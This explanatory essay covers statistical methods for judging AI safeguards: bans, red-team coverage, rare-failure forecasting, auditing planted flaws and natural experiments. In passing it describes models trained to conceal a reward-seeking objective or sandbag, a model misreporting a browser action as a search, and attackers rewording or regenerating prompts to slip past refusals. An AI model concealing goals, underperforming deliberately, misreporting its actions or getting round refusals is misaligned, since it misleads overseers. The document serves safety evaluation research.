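
A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. By the time Anthropic banned the account, the service could run the platform on its own computers with a local AI model. Anthropic acknowledges that the ban stopped the consultant's work with Claude but not the platform's deployment.

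Some bans may have prevented little because the operation was failing anyway. Anthropic says it stopped a French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites "before it could build an authentic audience". The network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of the articles Anthropic identified got little response. The sites were already publishing in September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December onwards, so the network had at least eleven weeks to find readers. It might have found them later, but its record gives little reason to expect that.

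OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) makes more modest claims. OpenAI banned two groups of accounts, one of which had produced posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. It found no sign that either campaign had spread beyond its own activity, and doesn't say what the operators did after the bans. X appears to have suspended some of the linked accounts independently.

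### What switching costs an attacker

These operators used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to reach ChatGPT from China even though they could have used Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI can't say why. People seldom go to that trouble for a tool that is no better than one they can use freely, so losing ChatGPT probably hindered them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already found that threat actors increasingly used several models. Using several makes switching easier, but it may also mean that no single model does everything they want.

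An obstacle that barely slows one attacker can stop another. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool, which a lone scammer may not have. Delaying attackers can also be valuable, particularly in cybersecurity. If attackers have to wait six months for an open-weight model that can find a certain kind of software flaw, defenders can use closed models to find and fix many of those flaws first. Delay helps less where defences take years to build.

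The displacement formula omits deterrence, because someone who expects a refusal and never tries doesn't show up as a blocked attempt. The formula can therefore understate a safeguard's benefit. A developer can't measure deterrence from its logs. If blocked attempts fall from 100 a month to 40, the people behind the other 60 may have given up, or they may be using a service like the biology platform, which sends prohibited requests straight to another model.

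Bans also deprive defenders of evidence when the banned user moves to a private model. Anthropic says that researchers in its biology cases inadvertently disclosed secrets that could help others prepare for threats. This is a reason to investigate before banning, and to share the findings. For example, OpenAI told Anthropic about people who had returned to its platform after earlier enforcement, and the tip led Anthropic to an account producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. That campaign reached no real audience, so stopping it probably prevented little, but the same cooperation could matter more against a capable attacker. If tips between companies cut the share of blocked attempts that succeed elsewhere from 70% to 50%, the original 100 blocks would prevent 50 attacks instead of 30.

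## Estimating what red-teaming has missed

When a developer bans an account, it has at least seen what the owner tried to do. It knows much less about failures that nobody has triggered yet. Red-teamers look for those before release, and their coverage is

failures found ÷ failures that exist

Red-teamers know how many failures they have found, but not how many exist. A team that finds 80 ways to make a model fail has found 80% of them if 100 exist and 8% if 1,000 exist.

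A developer can claim that few failures remain after such a search, or that the search found failures that would otherwise have reached users. The first claim depends on the unknown total number of failures. The second is a claim about additionality, and its baseline is which failures routine tests would have caught and which ones users would ever have run into. The second can be true when the first is false, because fixing 80 serious failures is worth doing even if 920 remain. But a find doesn't count towards the second claim if no ordinary user would ever have run into the failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that testers who optimise prompts can turn up failures too rare ever to occur in practice.

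Coverage also depends on whether one counts failures or the users who encounter them. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) is about ordinary software, where ten defects behind an obscure menu affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. A tester who finds only the sign-in defect has found 9% of the defects, but that defect causes perhaps 99% of the problems users encounter.

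### What a clean run of tests rules out

The simplest case is a test that finds nothing. Let p be the chance that a randomly chosen use of the model goes wrong. If n tests are independent, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

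After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If people use the model ten million times a day, that still allows up to 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but these tests can't show that. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million clean tests.

The bound also requires that the tests be independent and that the grader notice every failure. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles. Running 30 prompts 100 times each produces 3,000 results but only 30 draws from the prompts people might write. A kind of prompt that makes up 5% of real use has a 21% chance of not appearing among those 30.

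Trying each prompt once has the opposite weakness, because models usually choose their words with some randomness. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five open-weight models without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when the researchers took only its most likely reply. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each question, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. For many questions, the chance of a harmful answer on any one try is small but not zero, so someone who keeps regenerating the reply may eventually get one.

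### Attackers do not choose prompts at random

The rule of three applies to future uses only if they are drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Attackers violate this condition because they choose prompts that work. Ordinary users might never type a particular string of words, but an attacker who finds it can post it online for thousands of others to use.

Let a be the share of uses that come from attackers. If ordinary uses fail at rate p₀ and attackers' uses at rate p₁, then

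overall failure rate = (1 − a)·p₀ + a·p₁

With p₀ at one in a million and no attackers, ten million uses produce ten failures. If 1% of uses come from attackers who succeed once in 100 tries, the total is about 1,010. A developer could measure p₀ very precisely and still be wrong about the total by a factor of 100. *SCARCE* (2026), which estimates how often jailbreaks would succeed across a population of users, treats the adversarial share as an adjustable assumption. Its public sources of harmful requests are too small to represent what a real population of attackers would do (one contains about 200 distinct behaviours). p₁ also changes as attackers adapt.

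Red-teamers, like attackers, favour prompts that succeed, which makes their success rates hard to interpret. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red-teaming shifts its sampling towards such prompts. The results show where and how a model fails, but not how probable failure is.

Their method, RareTrap, tries to estimate the probability of failure. It generates prompts from a fixed random source, keeps those whose answers come closest to failing, generates more like them, and repeats. Multiplying the proportions at each stage gives the overall chance. If a tenth of prompts produce long answers, a tenth of those produce very long ones, and a fifth of those produce runaway ones, the chance of a runaway answer is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 500. RareTrap needed as few as 200 tests to estimate how often models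 produced excessively long answers. But the estimates changed substantially with the source of prompts, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in real use. The estimates are more useful for comparing two models than for predicting how often one model will fail.

### Failures that only one person reported

How often testers find the same failures is some evidence of how many they have missed. If every new report describes a failure already on the list, there is probably little left to find.

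The Good–Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the probability that the next report will describe a failure not yet seen. If a developer has 200 reports of failures, and 60 of them describe a failure that appears in no other report, the estimate is 60/200, or 30%. The reasoning is that any of the existing reports can be treated as if it were the next to arrive. It would describe a new failure if no other report described the same one, which is true of 60 of the 200 reports.

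The 30% is a share of failures, not of uses. If one use in 10,000 fails, about three in 100,000 fail in a way that nobody has reported. Fixing every kind of failure on the list would remove roughly 70% of the failures users meet. We can't tell from the estimate whether the remaining 30% comes from one kind of failure or a thousand.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas propose the estimator as a test of whether software is ready for release, and describe it as a conservative upper bound. They simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs. After 25 reports, the estimated unseen share averaged 29.3%, and the true share averaged 27.7%. After 50 reports, the averages were 8.1% and 7.7%. But the estimate is conservative only on average. With 25 reports, it equalled or exceeded the true share in 53% of simulations, so a developer relying on a single estimate would have been too optimistic almost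 half the time.

More reports narrow the error, but slowly. A theorem quoted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) implies that with 200 reports, the unseen share has at most a 5% chance of exceeding its average by about 12 percentage points. The true share could therefore be 40% or more, even though the estimate is 30%.

The way a developer collects reports can distort the estimate more than chance does. The calculation needs one entry for every encounter with a failure. A bug tracker that merges duplicates lists each failure only once, which makes the unseen share look like 100%. A bounty that pays only for new failures has much the same effect, because people have little reason to submit known ones. Copied reports lower the estimate. If 100 people submit a jailbreak they saw online, the 60 single reports become 60 out of 300, and the estimate falls from 30% to 20% even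 though nobody has searched further.

Fixing flaws also changes the estimate of what testing has missed. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas compare a bug to a closed door, because users can't encounter any defects behind it until someone fixes the bug. They present each estimate as valid only for the software in its current state. Likewise, if a developer patches the jailbreak that most attackers use, those attackers will try others, and the old reports contain little information about what they will find.

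### Comparing two teams' lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging some, releasing them, and checking how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used this method, called capture–recapture, for finding defects, and it could also work for red-teaming.

Two teams search the same model separately. The first finds 40 failures, the second finds 50, and 10 are on both lists. The first team therefore found 10 of the second team's 50, or 20%. If the second list is a fair sample of all the failures, the first team found 20% of the total, so the total is 40/0.2 = 200. In general,

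estimated total = (first team's finds × second team's finds) ÷ shared finds

Together the teams found 80 different failures, so their estimated coverage is 40%.

The same lists help assess the claim about additionality. The second team found 40 failures that the first had missed, and that count doesn't require an estimate of the total. The first team's work is an observed baseline for the second's, but whether those 40 failures would have reached users is a separate question.

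The total is more fragile, because it assumes that failures are equally easy to find or that the teams differ in what they find easy. Red-teamers read the same papers and try the same published jailbreaks. Here is an invented model with 20 easy failures and 400 hard ones. Each team finds every easy failure and 5% of the hard ones:

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that exist | 20 | 400 | 420 |
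| Found by each team | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Found by both teams | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Found by at least one team | 20 | 39 | 59 |

The formula gives a total of 40 × 40 ÷ 21, or about 76, and a coverage of 77%, but true coverage is 14%. The teams found many of the same failures because those failures were obvious to both, while in the formula a large overlap implies that few failures remain.

Teams with different specialities cause the opposite error. If one looks only at biology and the other only at hacking, they may find no failures in common, and the estimated total becomes infinite. The estimate also depends on which failures count as the same. Ten rewordings of one jailbreak could count as one failure or ten, and a developer that matches the two lists loosely will find more overlap and report higher coverage. When teams look for the same kinds of failure with similar methods, the coverage estimate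 is best read as an upper limit.

### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tried to forecast failures that a small test would not produce. They measured each query's chance of getting a harmful answer, rather than recording whether it got one. This chance is tiny for most queries, but they found that the highest chance in a set of queries grows in a regular way as the set gets larger.

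An invented example shows the pattern:

| Queries | Chance that the worst query gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

One in a million is 10⁻⁶ and one in 10,000 is 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrank by a third when the number of queries rose tenfold. The forecast assumes that it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest values in the test, rather than to two points. A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failures, and the rule of three would not have indicated that a later query would have a 1 in 60 chance of producing one.

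When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous. Low forecasts do more harm than high ones because they falsely reassure developers.

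A factor of ten either way is a wide margin, but such an estimate is still useful when the alternative is none. A more worrying problem is that the method assumes future queries will be like the test queries, so it doesn't allow for attackers who adapt or users who find new uses for the model. The largest simulated deployments were 1,000 times the size of the tests, whereas a popular model may answer billions of queries. Most of the forecasts were for the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because the researchers could compute that directly, but a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled full answers and looked for a key term anywhere in the text. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query's chance of producing the term would exceed 50%.

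When harmful answers are rare, estimating how often they occur by sampling full answers takes a very large number of samples. Angell and colleagues need fewer because they sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and then correct for the difference. If the unsafe version gives harmful answers half the time, and the real model is 5,000 times less likely to produce each of those answers, the real chance is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. They could estimate chances of about that size with 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's internals, which most outside testers lack. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a question could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to another.

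### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI avoids some of these problems by testing on what users actually wrote. As Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the company takes recent conversations with an older model, deletes the last reply, and has the new model write its own. This mostly splits the coverage problem into two that are easier to work on: replaying enough conversations and recognising the failures in them.

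For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and fixed the forecasts before looking at the rates in real use, although they had updated the method after the model's release. The natural baseline is to assume that the rates will not change from the previous model. The simulation's forecasts were more accurate than this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. They did better where forecasts are most useful, and were more accurate than the baseline in eight of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

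OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold in predicted rates across several releases. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers can reduce.

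Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can find something new. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automated audit found it when they later simulated that release. This is only one success, and the failure was fairly common. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing among a million replays, but at ten million conversations a day it would happen about once a day. The company still relies on red-teaming to find such rare failures, but red-teaming can't measure how many remain.

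### Searching for flaws that someone planted

Researchers can plant a known number of flaws in a model and measure what share auditors find. If they plant 20 and auditors find 15, the share is 75%. Suppose the auditors also find 30 natural flaws. If natural flaws are as likely to be found as planted ones, about 40 exist and 10 remain. If they are half as likely to be found, about 80 exist and 50 remain.

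In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the system that graded its answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams of auditors then investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Auditors can therefore uncover a concealed objective, but four teams are too few to establish how often they do, because three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

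Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They used an AI investigator instead of human teams so that they could repeat the search many times, and allowed the investigator ten guesses per attempt. It identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and 58% of the time with the best additional tool, which generates varied openings for the model to continue.

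How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered about as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51% of the time on models that learned the behaviour from written descriptions and received weaker training in secrecy. It succeeded 22% of the time on models that learned from demonstrations and received stronger training in secrecy. An auditor who found 30 natural flaws would estimate a total of about 58 using the first rate and 135 using the second.

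These auditors knew there was something to find, which real auditors don't. An auditor who suspects every model will never miss a flawed one. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), testers had 240 person-hours to work out which of five models were deliberately underperforming, and they classified only two correctly.

The main uncertainty is whether planted flaws resemble natural ones, and there is evidence for errors in both directions. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted flaws are too easy to find, because training on a narrow set of examples changes a small and readable part of the model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) tested this idea on 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. The researchers used seven training methods, adjusted so that the quirk showed up about equally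 often with each. Tools that read a model's internal activity still found the quirk much more easily in some versions than in others. It was often harder to find when the researchers mixed it into a stage of the model's ordinary training, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a flaw can damage the rest of the model, which might sometimes make the flaw too hard to find. One published set of models had learned a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car, but some could answer only "yes" or "no", so an auditor who asked for their reasons got none. Among the 19 models with harmless quirks that Wang and colleagues examined, those that had kept more of their general knowledge tended to have quirks that were easier to read from their internal activity. This is a correlation in a small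 sample, but it means that a tool's poor result on a damaged model may understate how well it would do on a healthy one.

No single correction can therefore convert auditors' success rate on planted flaws into the share of natural flaws they find. It would also help to test auditors on natural flaws that were discovered after release, as OpenAI did with calculator hacking. These flaws are still a biased sample because somebody noticed them, and flaws that nobody has noticed may be harder to find.

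### How hard the testers looked

Finding no more failures means little unless the search was thorough. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) records how many attack strategies testers try before one succeeds on each harmful task. Two AI agents might both have complied with 30% of tasks after 20 strategies, with one usually complying at the second strategy and the other at the eighteenth. A reader who saw only the 30% would not know that the first agent is far easier to attack, or that the second was still complying when the testers stopped.

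System cards describe this effort in different ways. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra lists the types of work: jailbreak testing by its own staff and outsiders, checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer work, and new rounds of automated red-teaming. OpenAI's safety overview for the same model adds difficult requests taken from real use and from human red-teamers. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview gives the participants, hours and access for its virus-protocol trial, but that trial measured uplift rather than searching for failures. Anthropic's research on its classifiers is a closer comparison, and it reported how many people attacked them and roughly how many hours they spent.

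The type of test limits what a developer can conclude from it. Rechecking old jailbreaks can show that known failures are gone, but it doesn't reveal new ones. New red-teaming can, but to judge what it missed, a reader would need to know how many hours the testers spent, how skilled they were and what access they had to the model. Testers who can switch off a filter or inspect the model's internals may find failures that would take others months to find. A reader could calculate the Good–Turing estimate from the number of times each failure was reported, including duplicates, and a capture–recapture estimate from separate lists of the failures each team found.

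The rule for when to stop testing also matters. If Anthropic had closed its week-long public jailbreak challenge after five days, it would have reported that nobody had got past all eight questions.

Stopping at the first good result is worse. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. Suppose that after each failed round, its developer applies a patch that does nothing and tests again with new prompts. The developer then has a 40% chance of getting a clean run within ten rounds. If it reports only that run, readers will apply the rule of three and conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. They could avoid this mistake if the developer reported every round, including how many failures each one found and what it changed between rounds.

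## Experiments and natural comparisons that can test safety claims

Finding out whether a safeguard reduces harm among real users requires observing users who don't have it, which a developer can't do by searching for failures before release, however thoroughly. The most direct way to get such a comparison group is randomised withholding, in which a developer switches the safeguard on for a random half of its accounts and compares the two halves.

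In an invented example, a developer with 200,000 accounts builds a filter against scams. A computer picks 100,000 accounts at random to get the filter on 1 March, and the others get it on 1 April. Investigators then count the accounts that people used for scams in March:

| Group | Accounts | Scam accounts in March |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 100,000 | 210 |
| No filter yet | 100,000 | 300 |

The filter's estimated effect is 90 fewer scam accounts per 100,000, a fall of 30%. The standard error measures how far chance typically moves such an estimate from the true effect. When the groups are the same size and the events are rare, it is roughly the square root of the total number of cases:

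√(210 + 300) ≈ 22.6

About 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value, so the filter probably prevented between 45 and 135 scam accounts per 100,000.

Both halves of the accounts went through the same March, so investigators don't have to assume how scams would have changed that month. But they need to count scams using a source that doesn't depend on the filter, such as victims' reports or a review of randomly chosen accounts by people who don't know which half each account is in. If they counted only the scams that the filter recognises, it would appear to stop every scam, because the ones it missed would never be counted.

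### Leaving some users unprotected

Withholding a filter for an experiment exposes scammers' victims to harm, and they never agreed to take part. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) raise this problem for social media in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*. Posts that a platform leaves up for an experiment can hurt other users, and malicious users could exploit the gap in moderation.

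How strong the objection is depends on the harm. A developer that doesn't know whether its scam filter works, or how many honest customers it blocks, can reasonably withhold it from half of its accounts for a month, especially if it decides in advance when it would end the trial early. Nobody should withhold a filter against instructions for making a pathogen to measure its effect. For conversations about suicide, a developer could protect every user and randomise between two versions of a safeguard that experts think are about equally good. That would show which version works better, but not how much either improves on having no safeguard.

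Displacement can also distort the comparison, as when loggers move into a control forest. Suppose each half would have had 300 scam accounts without the filter, and 40 of the 90 scammers it stops move to the unprotected half. The counts become 210 and 340, so the developer reports 130 fewer scam accounts in the protected half, although the trial prevented only 50 overall. If every account had the filter and those 40 could not move elsewhere, it would prevent 90 per 100,000. Spillover can also hide an effect if scammers hear about the filter and abandon both halves.

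*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends randomising at the level where people influence each other. If scammers switch between accounts that share a payment method, the developer would assign each group of linked accounts to the filter as a whole. This costs precision, because linked accounts tend to behave alike. With m accounts in each group and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance grows by a factor of

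1 + (m − 1)ρ

For groups of 100 accounts and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 2.98, and the standard error rises from 22.6 to about 39. The estimate of 90 is then 2.3 standard errors from zero instead of four. It would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level but not at the 0.5% level that the guidelines set for new causal claims.

Rare harms are a bigger obstacle, because a trial's power depends on the number of cases rather than the number of accounts. These are the approximate sizes that give a trial an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level:

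| True reduction in harm | Cases needed in the unprotected half | Accounts per half if 3 in 1,000 cause harm | Accounts per half if 1 in a million do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47 | 16,000 | 47 million |
| 30% | 148 | 49,000 | 148 million |
| 10% | 1,490 | 497,000 | 1.5 billion |

Randomised withholding therefore suits claims about common and mostly reversible harms, such as scams, spam or poor advice. It can't test a claim about an attack that might happen once in ten years. The trial would have to wait for 47 such attacks, which would be indefensible even if it were feasible.

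### Using a release that happens in stages

Companies often release a feature to a few users first because they lack the capacity to serve everyone at once. An expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called these phased releases an underused source of experimental evidence, and one that adds little expense because companies would stagger access anyway. If the company randomises the order, it withholds the feature from a random group of users until a fixed date. As long as it doesn't slow the release to collect more data, nobody waits longer than they otherwise would, which removes most of the ethical objection to withholding the feature.

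Paskov and colleagues think a phased release can approximate an experiment even without random order, if its timing depends on operational constraints such as infrastructure limits, geography or user tiers. Groups that get access at different times because of infrastructure limits are likely to be similar, but this is more doubtful for groups split by tier, because people who pay for the most expensive plan probably differ from free users in how they misuse a model.

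With four waves a week apart, the developer can compare each new wave with the accounts still waiting for the filter. It shouldn't use earlier waves as the comparison, because if the filter's effect builds over time, scams in those waves will still be falling and the comparison will understate the filter's effect in the newest wave. Once the last wave has the filter, no comparison group remains, so a four-week rollout can't show whether scammers find a way round it in the third month. Testing that would require a small random group that waits much longer, which raises the ethical problem again.

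### Comparing changes instead of levels

Laws and company-wide policies are not assigned at random, so simple before-and-after comparisons of their effects are hard to interpret. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) examined the risk from deepfakes around 22 such events, including state laws and platform bans. After a cluster of international measures in October 2023, the measured risk was 116.3% higher, though the rise was not statistically significant. The measures probably did not cause this rise, since the tools for making deepfakes were spreading anyway. The researchers call their findings descriptive for reasons like this.

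Difference-in-differences adds a comparison group. In another invented case, a company launches a safeguard in one region and not in another, and counts abuse reports per 100,000 accounts:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region with the safeguard | 80 | 60 | −20 |
| Region without it | 50 | 40 | −10 |

Reports fell by 20 in the first region, which had the safeguard, and by 10 in the second, which did not. The safeguard seems to prevent 20 reports if we look only at the first region's drop. If we instead compare the two regions only after the launch, it seems to cause 20, because the first region had more abuse to begin with. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second region's change from the first's, −20 − (−10) = −10, which gives an estimate of 10 reports prevented.

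The method assumes that without the safeguard, reports would have changed by the same amount in both regions, which statisticians call parallel trends. But the comparison region's drop of 10 reports was also a drop of 20%, so the four counts are equally consistent with abuse changing by the same percentage everywhere. In that case, reports in the first region would have fallen from 80 to 64 without the safeguard, and the effect is only 4 reports.

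The assumption also fails when a company launches a safeguard in response to a spike in abuse. Economists have seen this problem in job training, where people tend to enrol after an unusually bad year and their earnings would have recovered somewhat without the course. Similarly, if a region gets a safeguard because abuse has just doubled, abuse will often fall even without it. Difference-in-differences is most convincing when the launch date had nothing to do with recent abuse. It suits claims about laws and policies that apply to everyone in a place. If no single region has followed the same trend as the treated one, researchers can combine several into a synthetic control, as they did for forests.

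### Just above and just below a threshold

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used a cut-off that Facebook already had, so they did not have to withhold moderation from anyone. A classifier scores each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to break the rules on violence and incitement. Facebook hides comments that score above one threshold, and deletes those above a higher threshold and warns the users who posted them. Comments just above and just below the deletion threshold should be nearly identical, so a sudden difference in what users do next is probably due to deletion. This design is called regression discontinuity.

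Crossing the threshold didn't settle a comment's fate completely, because users can report comments that score below it and other systems exempt some that score above it. The researchers therefore calculated

effect of deletion = jump in later behaviour ÷ jump in the chance of deletion

For example, if crossing the threshold raised the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and lowered later violations by 0.06 per user, a deletion would prevent 0.06/0.5, or 0.12, later violations on average.

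A study of 412 million comments found that, in the week after a deletion, users with no recent violations had 0.12 fewer comments hidden or deleted, compared with an average of 0.23 among users just below the deletion threshold. Part of this drop came from people posting less, as they also wrote 4.6 fewer comments than the 13 typical of that group. But over four weeks, the drop in commenting faded while the drop in violations persisted, so deletion seems to have changed how people behaved and not just how much they wrote. Hiding comments had no detectable effect on later behaviour.

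The comments just below the deletion threshold were still above the hiding threshold, so the study mostly compares deletion with hiding, not with doing nothing. The estimated effect also applies only near the threshold. This design suits an AI developer deciding whether to lower its refusal threshold from 0.80 to 0.75, because that decision affects only borderline requests. It gives no evidence about blatant requests that score 0.99, which matter most for a claim about what the filter prevents overall.

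Attackers can spoil the comparison by rewording a request until it scores just under the threshold. The group just below would then contain the most persistent people, whose later misuse would make refusals look more effective than they are. An unusual pile-up of requests just below the threshold is a warning sign of this problem.

### Looking for effects where none should exist

Nobody can observe whether trends would have stayed parallel, but researchers can check whether a method produces effects that can't be real. Forest researchers did this by running placebo tests on places without projects. For the two regions above, a placebo test could use a period before either had the safeguard. If reports fell from 96 to 80 in the first region and from 60 to 50 in the second during that period, subtracting the changes would give −16 − (−10) = −6, an "effect" of a safeguard that didn't exist yet.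 In percentage terms, reports fell by a sixth in both regions, so the placebo effect would be zero. That would make it more believable that the trends stay parallel in percentage terms, and the better estimate of the safeguard's effect would be 4 reports, not 10. For regression discontinuity, researchers can similarly check for jumps at scores where nothing happens to the comment.

A negative control is an outcome that the safeguard can't affect but that most other influences would. If a filter screens only biology requests, a developer could use attempts to write malware as the control. If biology misuse falls by 30% and malware attempts fall by 25% in the same month, most of the fall in biology misuse probably has another cause, such as a wave of account bans. Subtracting the fall in malware attempts would understate the filter's benefit, however, if the filter also reduced those attempts,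 for example because users who made both kinds of request left after a biology request was refused.

Failing these tests is much more informative than passing them, because a comparison that passes may still be unsound if something else changed on the day the safeguard launched.

### How often the substitutes match an experiment

Researchers can test these methods on cases where they already know the answer, much as they test auditors by planting flaws. The economist Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 with an American job-training programme that had assigned people at random. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, describe the study and reanalyse the data. In the experiment, training raised yearly earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women. LaLonde then replaced the randomly assigned control group with people from national surveys and applied the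 standard statistical corrections of the time. The estimates varied widely, and many suggested that training had greatly reduced people's earnings.

The survey groups were very different from the trainees. In 1975, before the programme started, the trainees had earned about $3,000, while men in the two surveys had earned about $14,000 and $19,000. Newer methods are better at finding the few survey respondents who resemble the trainees. In a widely used subset of the data, where the experimental effect was $1,794, several of these methods produced estimates close to that figure using one survey, but estimates using the other ranged from $4 to $2,420.

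Imbens and Xu then ran a placebo test, using each method to estimate the effect of training on earnings in 1975. Every method produced a large negative estimate with both surveys, including the one that had seemed to give the right answer. Without the experiment, a researcher could not have known that the close match was partly luck, but the placebo test would have given them reason not to trust it.

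Better data might seem to be the solution, and few organisations have more data on their users than Facebook. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, took 663 randomised advertising experiments there and tried to recover the results by comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't, adjusting for over 5,000 characteristics of each user. The table gives the median increase in each kind of action:

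| Action | Experiment | Machine-learning adjustment | Matching similar users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method overstated the effect about threefold for page views and almost fivefold for purchases. The overstatement was worst where the true effect was smallest, as expected, because the same baseline error is larger relative to a small effect. Facebook's system shows ads to people who are likely to respond, and the researchers couldn't fully correct for that selection.

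Selection can also bias comparisons between AI users, but in either direction. If a safeguard activates only on suspicious accounts, comparing them with all other accounts will make the safeguard seem to cause misuse. A safety setting that careful customers choose for themselves will seem to prevent misuse they wouldn't have committed anyway.

Observational studies have a better record in some other fields. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, quotes a medical review that found little evidence that treatment effects in observational studies were larger than, or qualitatively different from, those in randomised trials. *How Biased are Observational Methods in Practice?* (Bernard, Bryan and colleagues, 2023) found that in trials of development programmes, the bias of observational methods averages zero but varies a great deal from study to study. The average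 of many studies may therefore be roughly right even though a single study can be far off. A later version, *How Much Should We Trust Observational Estimates?*, used 44 trials and found that once researchers allow for possible bias, even an infinitely large observational study can't reliably detect an effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. An effect of that size would move an average person to roughly the 62nd percentile.

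Regression discontinuity has done much better. *The Internal and External Validity of the Regression Discontinuity Design* (Chaplin, Cook and colleagues, 2018) pooled 15 comparisons with randomised trials and found an average bias below 0.01 standard deviations, although individual estimates varied more, especially in small samples. *Three Conditions under Which Experiments and Observational Studies Produce Comparable Causal Estimates* (Cook, Shadish and Wong, 2008) points out that experiments are still more precise and rest on clearer assumptions.

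The results probably differ because, with a threshold, researchers know exactly what determined who got the treatment. With the Facebook ads, they had thousands of facts about each person but not the full details of the auctions that determined who saw which ads. Developers who want outsiders to evaluate a safeguard should therefore record why it activated for some users and not others.

### Running the same agent many times

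Many of these difficulties disappear when the subjects are AI agents. Researchers can start an agent from the same point hundreds of times, change one thing it sees, and compare the results without putting a real victim at risk. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) did this with simulated mental-health conversations. The study replaced a worrying chatbot reply with a safer one and let both versions of the conversation continue. After the replacement, the chatbot's next reply was safer too, and the difference lasted for the five further exchanges the study tracked. A conversation with a real patient can't be restarted from the same point, but a simulated patient may not react as a real one would.

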